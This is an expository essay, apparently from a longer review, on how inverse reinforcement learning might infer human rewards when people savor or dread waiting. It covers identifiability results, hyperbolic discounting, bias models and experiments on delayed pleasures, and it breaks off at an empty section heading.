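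In *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018), Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues recorded brain activity from 23 people who could win 20 cents or nothing in a lottery. Before each draw, participants could choose to see cards that revealed the result early, which was sometimes free and sometimes cost part of any winnings. They strongly preferred to see the cards when they were free, and chose them less often as the price rose, but still sometimes paid. An electrical signal that usually reflects whether rewards are better or worse than expected also reflected whether the cards were more or less informative than expected. The design made these two quantities independent. However, a weaker version of the pattern appeared for cards that carried no information, so the signal may partly reflect something else.

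People will also accept pain to get information they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even high pain in nearly half of trials to learn the outcome of a coin-flip lottery that they could not influence. They wanted the information more when the expected winnings were larger, which a desire for information for its own sake does not explain.

*Curiosity or savouring?* compares the two motives. Participants were more willing to wait for an outcome when it was more uncertain, as curiosity predicts. They were also willing to wait in 55 percent of trials with gains but only 36 percent of those with losses, as savouring predicts. Uncertainty had a similar effect in both kinds of trial, so people probably have both motives.

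A one-time reward for each bit of information cannot explain a preference that grows with the wait, because the reward would be the same whether the food came in five seconds or fifty. A small penalty for every second of uncertainty would explain it, and Araya-López and colleagues' framework can easily represent one. But a pigeon that chooses certain food is never uncertain, so the penalty gives it no reason to switch to the gamble. Boosted anticipation explains both the effect of delay and the switch to the gamble, although the evidence for the switch comes from very few birds.

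Early news can also prevent disappointment. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, describes an employee who will receive a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000. If the employee dislikes disappointment more than they like a pleasant surprise, they should ask now how much it will be. But partial news may be worse than none. A job seeker who could end up with a great, a mediocre or a poor job may not want to hear only that the mediocre one has been ruled out, since this leaves an even chance of the largest disappointment.

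### Postponing the same treat every week

The champagne is a different case because no outside event fixes the date, and the person can open the bottle on any evening. In the earlier example, the best delay is always seven days from the moment of choosing, so each Wednesday the person postpones the champagne to the following Wednesday.

Someone who never noticed this pattern would get 0.28 from each week of savoring. An endless series of such weeks is worth 4.13 after discounting, about four times as much as the champagne. All of this pleasure depends on the false belief that they will drink the champagne. A person who foresees the weekly postponement doesn't expect to ever drink it, so they have nothing to savor.

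Loewenstein suggests a case between these extremes, in which each broken plan makes the next one harder to believe. Waiting a week loses 0.07 of the champagne's value, so once savoring falls below about a quarter of its full strength, waiting is no longer worthwhile and the person opens the bottle.

People can put off a pleasure without savoring it. In *Lost time undermines return behavior*, people delayed returning to something pleasant more often after a long gap than after a short one. In one experiment, choosing to delay made them less happy at the time, whereas savoring should have made them happier.

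Bushong gives the example of a $10,000 holiday that is well worth its price if the buyer counts the months of looking forward to it, but not nearly worth it otherwise. If all but $50 is refundable, the buyer will cancel just before leaving, because by then the anticipation is over and the holiday alone is worth less than the refund. Someone who foresees this can't look forward to the holiday, so they don't buy it. If no refund is possible, the same person buys the holiday, looks forward to it and goes.

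Removing an option therefore makes this person better off, which never happens to someone who maximizes an ordinary reward and makes no mistakes. An IRL program would infer that the person did not much like holidays if given only data from the refundable offer, and the opposite if given only data from the nonrefundable one.

### Anticipatory feelings and time inconsistency

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the standard theory of choice under risk to include feelings that people have before they know the outcome, and showed that these feelings can make plans inconsistent over time. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents. Human-Sensor and Cyber-Physical Systems*, rewrites their model as a decision process with two steps. Besides the physical states $s_1$ and $s_2$, there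 is a psychological state at each step:

$$z_1=\psi\big(s_1,\,a_1,\,\{p(a_2\mid s_1,a_1,\mu_2)\}\big),\qquad z_2=(s_2,\,a_2,\,a_1)$$

The state of mind at the first step, such as anxiety, depends on the physical state, the first action and the probability of each possible second action. Those probabilities depend on $\mu_2$, the person's own policy for the second step.

Ordinary planning relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the time comes to carry it out. The principle fails here because, at the first step, the person wants a second action that is both good in itself and pleasant to anticipate. By the second step, the anticipation is over and only the action's direct effects matter.

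Bushong shows this with a savings example. Suppose a person has $18,000 to spend over three periods, earns no interest and does not discount the future. Each period, they value the logarithm of what they spend, and they enjoy anticipating later spending as much as the spending itself. At the start, the second period's spending counts twice, once in anticipation and once when it happens, and the third period's counts three times. The best plan is to spend $3,000, then $6,000, then $9,000. When the second period arrives, its spending counts only once and the third period's counts twice, so the person spends $5,000 instead of the planned $6,000 and leaves $10,000 for the third. The plan changes without hyperbolic discounting, the usual explanation for time inconsistency.

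One way to predict such behavior is to treat the person at each step as a separate player in a game. The last player chooses what is best at the end, the one before chooses what is best given that choice, and so on back to the start. No player wants to abandon the resulting plan partway through. Krishnamurthy points out that there may be several such plans with different values, whereas in an ordinary MDP all optimal policies have the same value.

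### Plans that a person can believe in

Working backward in this way requires that the last choice not depend on what the person expected earlier, but Kőszegi considers cases where it does. An athlete recovering from knee surgery who expects to regain full strength has more energy for training, while one who expects little may not train at all. The expectation and the later choice depend on each other, so working backward has no starting point.

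In Kőszegi's solution, called personal equilibrium, the person does what is best at each step given the expectations they already have, and those expectations must match what the person will do. The table applies numbers from two of Kőszegi's examples to exercise and to a restaurant meal.

| The person expects to | Value of doing so | Value of doing the other thing |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 3 | 2 |
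| Not exercise | 1 | 0 |
| Eat a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| Eat a rich meal | 1 | 0 |

A plan is consistent if doing what one expected is at least as good as doing the alternative. Planning to exercise and planning not to are both consistent, so an optimist who expects to exercise does, and a pessimist who expects not to doesn't. The pessimist is worse off but would not gain by exercising, because exercise is worth 0 to someone who did not expect to do it.

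In the restaurant, expecting a light meal and eating it would be worth 2. But someone who expects a light meal prefers to surprise themselves with a rich one, so the plan is not believable. The only consistent plan is the rich meal, worth 1. The person has the same utility function before and during the meal, so the time inconsistency does not require any change in preferences.

Options that a person never uses can also change what they do. For example, an athlete who could settle for a half-hearted training program becomes discouraged and does not train. If a motivating trainer is available instead of that program, the athlete trains hard alone, knowing they could not get stuck doing nothing. Giving each outcome a fixed score cannot explain both choices.

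When several plans are consistent, a theory also has to specify which one the person follows. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, assume that people choose their favorite among the plans they can believe they will follow. On this view, everyone in the exercise example would exercise. Kőszegi is more cautious, because a person with a gloomy outlook may not be able to adopt a hopeful one at will.

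The champagne drinker has many consistent plans. Suppose they believe that if they miss the planned evening, they will not open the bottle until 30 days later. On the planned evening, drinking is worth 1.00 and waiting 30 days is worth 0.996, so they drink. On each of the 29 days before it, the planned evening is close enough that waiting is worth more than 1.00, so they wait. The 30-day cycle can start on any day, which gives 30 different plans, from drinking tonight to drinking in 29 days. The best is to drink in seven days, which is worth 1.21. A person can therefore keep the savoring without outside commitment, but only if they believe that missing the date would lead to a long delay.

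### A reward that depends on the policy

In all the earlier repairs, the modeler could write the reward as a function of an enlarged state before knowing what the agent would do. Here, today's reward depends on the policy $\pi$, because the policy determines what the person can reasonably expect:

$$r_t=r\big(s_t,\,a_t,\,b^{\pi}_t\big)$$

where $b^{\pi}_t$ is the person's belief about the future if they follow $\pi$. Two people with the same past, the same bottle and the same evening ahead can receive different rewards because one plans to drink on Saturday and the other expects to keep postponing. Adding more past events to the state cannot separate them unless those events determine the plan.

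Kőszegi proves that this complication matters only when a person's choices show self-fulfilling expectations, time inconsistency or a preference about when to receive news. Otherwise, the person behaves exactly like someone who maximizes the expected utility of physical outcomes alone. The friend's visit on a fixed date involves none of the three, which is why a countdown was enough.

In the other cases, the IRL method has to change. A standard program tests a candidate reward function by solving for the best policy and comparing it with the observed behavior. When the reward depends on the policy, the program has to find every plan that is still best once the person expects to follow it, and then make an assumption about which one the person follows. In the champagne example, the same preferences are consistent with opening the bottle on any of 30 evenings.

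Adding the plan to the state as another variable would not work either. If the agent could set its plan freely and earn reward from savoring it, then every Wednesday it would set the plan to opening the bottle a week later. It would collect 0.28 each time and never open the bottle, for a total of 4.13. To prevent this, the designer has to allow only plans that the agent would carry out.

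## Inferring discounting and biases together with the reward

A reward learner can also keep the reward simple and use the same choices to estimate more about the person, such as their discount factor, rationality coefficient or a particular bias. This can correct mistakes about what the person wants. But if the learner's model leaves out the real reason for a choice, as it usually leaves out savoring, the learner will attribute the choice to something else.

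### Four learners and a delayed pleasure

In the numerical example of Loewenstein's savoring model, a bottle of champagne is worth 1.00 tonight, 1.16 on day 3 and 1.00 on day 30. Suppose four learners watch this person choose many times between tonight and day 3. The unrounded difference in value is 0.165, so with a rationality coefficient of 1 the person waits 54 percent of the time. Each learner then predicts how the person will choose between tonight and day 30, when the person is indifferent between the two.

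| What the learner assumes | What it infers | Predicted chance of preferring day 30 to tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking is worth 1; any discount factor | Discount factor of 1.05 a day | 97% |
| Discount factor of 0.99; drinking may be good or bad | Drinking is worth −5.55 | 81% |
| Discount factor of 0.99; drinking is good | Choices are random | 50% |
| Discount factor of 0.99; drinking is worth 1; waiting has its own reward | Each day of waiting is worth 0.066 | 81% |

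The first learner takes the cube root of 1.165 and gets a discount factor of about 1.05. Day 30 is ten three-day steps away, so it predicts that the bottle will be worth 4.6 by then. Adding the day 30 value to its data would not help much. A least-squares fit to all three values gives a factor of 1.0004, which makes the bottle worth about the same every day and does not capture the savoring.

Most programs do not allow a discount factor above 1. If the factor is 0.99 and drinking is worth $R$, then drinking after $T$ days is worth $0.99^T R$, and a later date can be better only if $R$ is negative. The second learner therefore infers that the person dislikes champagne. Given a choice between champagne tonight and nothing, the person would take the champagne 73 percent of the time, but this learner predicts less than 1 percent. Dread causes the opposite mistake, because someone who hurries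 to the dentist to get it over with seems to enjoy going.

A designer might rule out the second explanation by requiring $R$ to be positive. The best fit is then $\beta=0$, as it was for the ten bottles in the first champagne example. The predicted choices depend only on the product $\beta R$, so the learner cannot distinguish a person who chooses at random from one who does not care about champagne.

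Other choices can settle that question without explaining the delay. Suppose the person also picks champagne over nothing ten times out of ten, and postpones it ten times out of ten. The best fit for $\beta R$ is now about 4.1. The model correctly predicts that the person nearly always takes the champagne, but it gives each delay only a 47 percent chance. Under the model, ten delays in a row would be a coincidence with a probability of about 1 in 1,900.

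The fourth learner comes closest to the truth because it infers that the person likes both champagne and waiting for it. But its reward for waiting is the same every day. It values the bottle at 2.45 on day 30, and at 6.55 if nobody ever opens it.

### Many rewards behind one pattern of behavior

The second and fourth learners predict the same 81 percent because their rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect choices between dates. One values drinking on day $T$ at $-5.55\times 0.99^T$, and the other at 6.55 more. No amount of data about when the person drinks could show whether they dislike champagne or enjoy waiting for it.

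Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this ambiguity exactly for maximum-entropy agents, whose choices follow a softmax rule. Take any observed policy $\pi$ and pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces that policy and makes each state worth $v(s)$:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

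With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behavior gives only $n(k-1)$ independent equations and leaves $n$ numbers undetermined. In the champagne example, raising $v$ by 6.55 for the state with a full bottle turns one learner's reward into the other's. The reward for drinking rises from −5.55 to 1.00, and the reward for a day of waiting rises from 0 to $6.55-0.99\times 6.55$, or about 0.066.

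Rawat and Rust point out an even simpler reward that always fits the behavior perfectly, which is the logarithm of each action's probability. This reward is generally wrong, and the error matters when circumstances change. If the person could give the bottle away, the second learner would predict that they do, while the fourth would predict that they keep it.

Cao and colleagues show how a second person's behavior can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two people have the same reward function but different discount factors, both known to the learner. If the environment meets a condition they call value-distinguishing, then either no reward fits both people, or the reward is unique up to a constant added to every step. The condition, which the champagne example satisfies, rules out cases where a change in one person's state values could always be matched by a change in the other's.

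Suppose, for instance, that a second person has a discount factor of 0.9 per day. If both people dislike champagne, with a reward of −5.55, the second person should choose day 3 over tonight 82 percent of the time. If both like it and also enjoy waiting, this falls to 48 percent, because the small daily rewards from waiting no longer make up for the delay. An observer could easily tell the two explanations apart. If the second person's discount factor were 0.98 instead, the predictions would be 58 and 53 percent, so small errors in the data could reverse the conclusion. Cao and colleagues warn that statistical error can make their result unstable in this way.

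A known deadline can take the place of the second person. If the bottle will be worthless after Sunday, the choice on Sunday evening shows whether the person likes champagne, and earlier choices then reveal the value of waiting. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that stay the same from step to step. But savoring grows as the event approaches, so its reward changes with time. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward may change with time, the learner can again freely choose the value of every state at every step, except for the known values at the end.

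### When the discount factor is unknown

Nobody knows a person's discount factor in advance, so Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to infer it along with the reward from several experts who share a goal but look ahead by different amounts. In one of their examples, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, which would suggest that the more aggressive doctors have a smaller discount factor.

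They tested this in three small simulated worlds, trying every combination of discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. In one world, experts weighed the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two experts, for every pair of discount factors, some reward function fitted the behavior perfectly. About 40 percent of these reward functions worked badly on new tasks. With a third expert, only the true discount factors fitted.

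The third expert helps because each additional expert supplies a full set of choice probabilities but adds only one unknown value per state, so the equations soon outnumber the unknowns. Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. That reading is generous, because the experiment used only three tiny worlds with exact policies. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not their values.

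In the champagne example, the method would need three people who feel exactly the same about champagne and differ only in patience. It would also consider only discount factors up to 1, so it could not find even the misleading discount factor of 1.05.

Investment advisers may want more flexible weights, since a client may care more about money in the year their child starts college. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, let the weight on each date be anything between 0 and 1, so weights can rise over time. They give conditions under which a client's investment and spending decisions reveal both the weights and the utility functions, although their learning algorithm covers only exponential discounting. Weights of 0.86 tonight, 1 on day 3 and 0.86 on day 30 would reproduce the relative values of the champagne. But they would also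 make a beer or a sandwich more valuable on day 3, whereas savoring adds value only to things the person looks forward to.

### The gym membership

Many psychologists think that people discount hyperbolically, which makes their plans inconsistent over time. In an example from Skalse and Abate with weights of $1/(1+t)$, a person can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, exercise one step later at a cost of 16, and enjoy benefits worth 30 one step after that. Going home is worth 0 at any point. At the start, the full plan is worth

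$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

so it beats going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, and going home is better.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle this conflict. A resolute person keeps to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A naive person buys the membership without foreseeing the change of mind, then goes home. A sophisticated person predicts that they would not exercise, so they don't buy the membership. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals, so under it all three behave identically.

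Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each type and ask what unlimited observations would reveal about the reward. In nearly any environment, for every reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behavior but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the person's weight on a one-step delay equals the exponential discount factor. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help a person act on their preferences without the bias.

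The gym example shows what can go wrong. These two reward functions produce identical behavior in a naive person who discounts hyperbolically:

| Buying | Exercising | Benefits afterwards | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise, worth 13 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home, worth 1 |

In both cases, when the person starts out, buying the membership looks 1 unit better than going home, and once they are at the gym, exercising looks 1 unit worse than going home. With a rationality coefficient of 1, both people buy the membership 73 percent of the time and then exercise 27 percent of the time. But one wants to get fit and keeps giving in to temptation, while the other likes being a member and gets nothing from exercise. A machine that urged both to work out would help only the person who wants to get fit.

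The ambiguity in the previous examples was less harmful because, with exponential discounting, changing $v(s)$ shifts the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount. The best plan therefore stays the same as long as the environment and discount factor do. This doesn't hold with hyperbolic discounting, because the person weighs the same two moments differently on different days.

In Skalse and Abate's framework, a later pleasure cannot have more weight than the same pleasure today. Under this framework, a person who postpones a simple pleasure must either dislike it or be choosing partly at random, as in the champagne calculations.

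### Inferring biases from a walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. The possible agents differ in how much they value each outcome, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how noisily they choose, and whether they discount hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounters are either naive or sophisticated. The program starts with uniform probabilities over these possibilities and updates them by Bayes' rule using an agent's observed actions.

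In the main example, an agent walks through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop, and she ends up eating donuts. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner who modestly prefers the cafe. If she liked the cafe much more than donuts, she would have resisted the donuts. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated planner with similar tastes would.

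Beth's beliefs are another possible explanation for her route. If it also passes a noodle shop that is closed today, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The program allows for such possibilities, and infers that she strongly likes noodles only to the extent that she believed the shop was open.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program a record of three lunches, in which one agent ate donuts twice and went to the vegetarian cafe once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full model gave a 59 percent probability that the agent prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 54 percent agreed (margin of error 7 points).

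These numbers are close to even odds, and the margin of error for the human answers includes 50 percent. The 59 percent also depends on the program's starting assumptions, and rises if very noisy agents are assigned a lower probability. Stronger support comes from 120 participants who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it prefer the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best one for Beth's. But Alice was not a real person whose preferences could confirm the answer, so the experiment tested only whether the program's inferences about other people's choices match those that people make.

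A program of this kind can mistake savoring for procrastination. In the restaurant model, each meal has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so that donuts can be tempting now and regrettable later. Suppose the program considers the possibility that opening the champagne costs 4 right away, perhaps in effort, and brings a benefit of 10 a week later. With hyperbolic weights of $1/(1+t)$ and time in weeks, the values are:

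| Open the bottle | This week | Next week | In two weeks | In three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

These values rise and fall like those of Loewenstein's savoring model. A naive planner with these preferences also puts off opening the bottle every week, as Loewenstein's drinker may do. But the best help for the procrastinator is a push to open the bottle now, because the benefits exceed the costs by 6 and delay adds nothing. The same push would take away a week of anticipation that someone who savors was enjoying.

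### Learned biases and wrong ones

Hand-written models of bias can only represent the biases their designers thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person turns rewards into actions, then used it to infer the reward. They had to assume either that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

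Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but an approximate neural planner did so much worse than exact calculation that the loss outweighed this benefit. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore gave the learner an exact model of the bias to see how much knowing it could help.

One study simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. Surprisingly, a correctly modeled bias often made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Given enough data, every bias except one based on loss aversion improved inference at one or more strengths.

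An irrational person can reveal more about what they want than a rational person, because their behavior varies more with their preferences. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so watching this driver taught the learner almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead instead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching this driver reduced the learner's uncertainty about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

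The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the learner's initial guess. This can also happen when a person postpones drinking champagne because they savor the anticipation. Suppose the learner thinks champagne is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 to the person, and assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and a rationality coefficient of 1. After seeing the person postpone it by three days ten times, the learner is 82 percent sure that they dislike champagne. After thirty times, it is 99 percent sure.

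An approximately correct model of a person's biases may be enough to infer their reward. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But none of their eight models includes savoring, and a model of short-sightedness can't approximate savoring because the two push choices in opposite directions.

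### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behavior, even with a preference for simple explanations, can separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behavior. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

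Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Someone who keeps champagne until Saturday might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. They might want nothing and act from fixed habit. Or they might be anti-rational, always choosing what they like least, with a reward opposite to the rational person's. All three explanations fit everything the person does in every situation, so observing more environments does not help distinguish them. It helps in Cao and colleagues' theorem because that theorem assumes the planner is known.

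A preference for simplicity does not rule out these strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given a program for the policy $\pi$, a short fixed addition turns it into any of the three explanations. For instance, the addition might read "the reward is 1 for doing what this policy does". In the other direction, the true planner and reward together already give a program for the policy. This means that

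$$K(\text{strange pair})\ \le\ K(\pi)+c_1\ \le\ K(\text{true pair})+c_1+c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that do not depend on how complicated the person is. The strange explanations are therefore never much more complex than the true one. They may well be simpler, because the true pair also contains information about which actions are mistakes, and this information is not in the policy.

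The argument covers only inference from behavior and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner also needs "normative assumptions" about which parts of behavior reflect preferences, and that these can be simple. Every method in this section makes such assumptions. Evans and colleagues allow only a few kinds of planner, which excludes anti-rational people from the start. Shah and colleagues assume near-optimal planning or known rewards. Econometricians often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, such as leaving the market. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. This let them infer what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

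Other evidence can help too. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and whose regret suggests that smoking is not what they value most. Expressing regret is also behavior, so using it as evidence requires assuming that people tend to mean what they say. That is easier to accept than the assumption that everyone is rational, though people can be wrong about themselves. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because checking an inferred reward against a real person's true one requires another way of finding out what the person wants.

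An assumption about biases also determines what counts as a preference. If the allowed planners include procrastination and the allowed rewards exclude savoring, the program will classify a deliberate delay as a mistake regardless of the data.

### Models that leave out anticipation

None of the learning methods in this section includes anticipatory utility. The work of Evans and colleagues comes close in one respect, since it infers an agent's beliefs about the world, but those beliefs only affect where the agent goes. In their models, an agent who wrongly expects the noodle shop to be open gets no pleasure from looking forward to noodles on the way.

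Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who use readers' decisions to pay for the next episode of serialized fiction to infer what those readers value. Readers in this model weigh the price of an episode against the expected value of continuing the story. Suspense could therefore affect the inferred reward of reading an episode, but the model has no separate term for enjoying the wait between episodes.

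Story and colleagues fitted models of dread to people's choices, and Iigaya and colleagues did the same for savoring. But both groups set the outcomes and delays in their experiments, whereas an IRL program learning from everyday behavior would have to infer the value of the event, the strength of savoring and the discount rate together.

Loewenstein's formula shows how hard this could be. Two people can both prefer a seven-day delay but savor differently. The original example had a discount rate of 1 percent a day, a vividness of 0.1, and anticipation that faded at 30 percent a day. With the same discount rate, a vividness of 0.045 and fading at 20 percent also make seven days the best delay. The two people value longer waits differently, with day 30 worth 1.00 to the first and 0.92 to the second. With a rationality coefficient of 1, an observer would need nearly 5,000 choices between tonight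 and day 30 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. With a coefficient of 10, about 50 would be enough.

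## Telling savoring from error

Behavior alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so a learner needs some other reason to interpret a postponed pleasure as savoring or as an error. One such reason is that people choose when events happen partly because they foresee the savoring or dread they will feel while they wait. Their choice of timing is therefore evidence about the wait, and a reward model should not dismiss it as noise. These feelings also matter to people's well-being, so a machine acting for someone should account for the wait as well as the event.

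### Testing the premises

The first premise is best supported for dread. Story and colleagues cite experiments in which people's heart rate and their skin's electrical response rose roughly exponentially just before an expected shock, as dread does in Loewenstein's model. The evidence for savoring is weaker. Dawson and Johnson found in survey data that people's well-being was barely higher in years when they expected to be better off. Some people clearly enjoy waiting, but a learner can't assume that any given person does.

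People who think well-being consists of pleasant experience will readily accept the second premise, and those who think it consists of getting what one wants can accept it whenever someone wants to enjoy the wait. The premise is harder to accept for pleasures that rest on a false belief. The champagne drinker who never notices that they always postpone opening the bottle gets more pleasure from savoring than from the champagne. If only feelings count, a helpful machine should keep this person from noticing. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to limit the premise, for instance by counting only the anticipation of events that will probably happen.

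Testing the third premise requires a choice that affects only the wait. In *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice*, Harris (2012) fixed the date of a very unpleasant event and let people choose only when to learn of it. Their choices supported dread as a motive. But across five studies, some people deferred pain, embarrassment and rejection as long as possible, while many others chose to have them immediately. Most people preferred to postpone losses of money and property.

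### Wrong forecasts

People may postpone a pleasure because they wrongly predict the outcome. UCLA Anderson Review's *When Delayed Gratification Backfires* describes research by Suzanne Shu and Marissa Sharif on saving treats for a special occasion. In one experiment, over 400 students imagined having a free pass to one of 15 weekly concerts. They learned each week who was playing but never saw the full schedule. Among students who reported little regret, those with an ordinary pass and the chance to buy more used the free pass in week 7 on average, for an act they ranked about 10th out of 20. Those with a single VIP pass waited until week 10 on average and saw an act they ranked about 14th. Shu and Sharif conclude that people overestimate the chance of a perfect occasion and fear regretting an early choice.

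Nobody lived through the 15 weeks, so these students were not savoring anything. The experiment shows that another motive can cause delay, but it does not rule out savoring when the wait is real.

Forecasts and choices can also differ. Frederick and Loewenstein report an experiment by Christopher Hsee with two sequences of four dinners. The price rose from $20 to $50 in one sequence and fell from $50 to $20 in the other, which cost $10 more in total. Although 68 percent of people predicted that the rising sequence would be the better experience, 51 percent chose the falling one, so at least 19 percent chose the sequence they expected to enjoy less.

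The reply to this objection is that a reward model should count the enjoyment people actually get from a wait, not what they predict. Forecasting errors make choices a poorer guide to feelings, which weakens the third premise but not the first two. If someone overestimates how much they will enjoy looking forward to a trip, the model should lower its estimate of their savoring, but not to zero.

### Preferences that depend on the question

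If a preference disappears when an experimenter rewords the question, it may not have been a real preference. In experiments by Story and colleagues, dread mostly persisted when the wording changed. People chose the earlier shocks 73.7 percent of the time when the experimenters described them as pain, and 67.3 percent of the time when described as relief from something worse.

Frederick and Loewenstein's results are less reassuring. They described to students three tasks for three consecutive days: an electric shock and a blood sample, holding a hand in ice water, and counting words. Of 131 students who chose an order, 73 percent wanted the shock first and the counting last. Other students, who said how much they would need to be paid for one order or the other, asked for about the same amount for both.

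People may price two orders equally even if they care about the order, because they may think it unreasonable to charge extra for dread. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that a person's true preference should reflect how they rank competing goals, not just which goal a question brings to mind. That suggests asking both questions together. When they asked 140 students both questions about the order of two dinners, 131 gave consistent answers, and about two thirds preferred the better dinner first. But 76 percent said they would pay more for this order when the pricing question came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second, so even asking both questions does not give a neutral answer.

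Other findings suggest that such preferences are not just confusion. In the ketchup study, people who chose to eat the ketchup that day scored higher on a ten-item reasoning test than those who put it off (4.8 versus 3.4). Frederick and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between people's discount rates for gains and losses is slightly larger when they answer both kinds of question than when they answer only one. If people saw this gap as an inconsistency, they should have narrowed it when answering both.

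### Rising wages and worse pain

The preference for a rising salary looks more plainly mistaken, because a worker could take a falling salary, save part of the early pay, and end up better off. Yet people kept the preference after Loewenstein and Sicherman explained this to them. Frederick and colleagues contrast this with errors in probability that people recognize once they reflect. They suggest two good reasons for the preference. Workers may doubt that they would save the extra early pay, or they may feel uneasy about what a falling wage means.

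An employer could find out which reason applies by paying the falling salary into an account that releases $23,000 in the first year, rising to $27,000 in the fifth. The interest, about $630 in the earlier example, would be left over. A worker who lacked only self-control should accept this offer, while one who sees a falling salary as a sign of failure might refuse it. Neither is necessarily making a mistake, but the first worker wants rising pay only as a way to save. A reward model that valued rising pay for its own sake would therefore give this worker bad advice once the account existed.

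Dread can also lead people to accept a worse outcome to have it sooner. In a second experiment, Story and colleagues asked 30 people to choose between imaginary dental appointments that differed in date and pain, and told them that the timing would not affect their dental health. Fifteen leaned toward earlier appointments, three toward later ones, and 12 had no clear preference. As a group, they accepted more severe pain to get the appointment over with.

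If dread counts, the more painful appointment may be better overall. In the earlier dental example, an appointment was worth −1.00 today and −1.21 in a week. A treatment next week that was a tenth less painful would still be worth −1.09, so a person who chooses the more painful treatment today suffers less in total. This defense holds only if pain and dread are all that is at stake, so it does not justify refusing a treatment that works better but takes a week to arrange.

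### Where taste ends and bias begins

These replies rely on judgments about which reasons are good. Armstrong illustrates the problem in *Three anchorings* with three ways to change what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, people think about the last two digits of their social security number before naming a price, and the digits influence the price. In the second, one seller is polite and another is very rude. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other is disgusting.

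In each case a single detail changes and the price changes with it. Almost everyone would call the first effect a bias and the third a preference. Armstrong expects disagreement about the second, because the seller's manners do not affect the chocolates but may still be a reason to shop elsewhere. (The first effect is a known experimental result, while the other two are predictions.)

In savoring, the detail that changes is the date of the dinner. People who think only the dinner matters will treat a preference for next weekend as an error, like the effect of the social security digits, while people who think the days before it matter too will treat the preference as a taste. Learning that the person enjoys those days supports calling it a taste, and learning that they changed their answer when an experimenter reworded the question supports calling it an error. But people could agree on every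 such fact about the worker with the rising salary and still disagree about whether pride in a rising salary is worth $630.

Armstrong proposes that machines learn to distinguish preferences from errors using the models people have of themselves and one another, because people often agree about who is being irrational. The proposal works best in clear cases. A preference for rising wages is harder to classify, because economists who call it a mistake disagree with the workers who choose it.

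### An assistant that keeps the calendar

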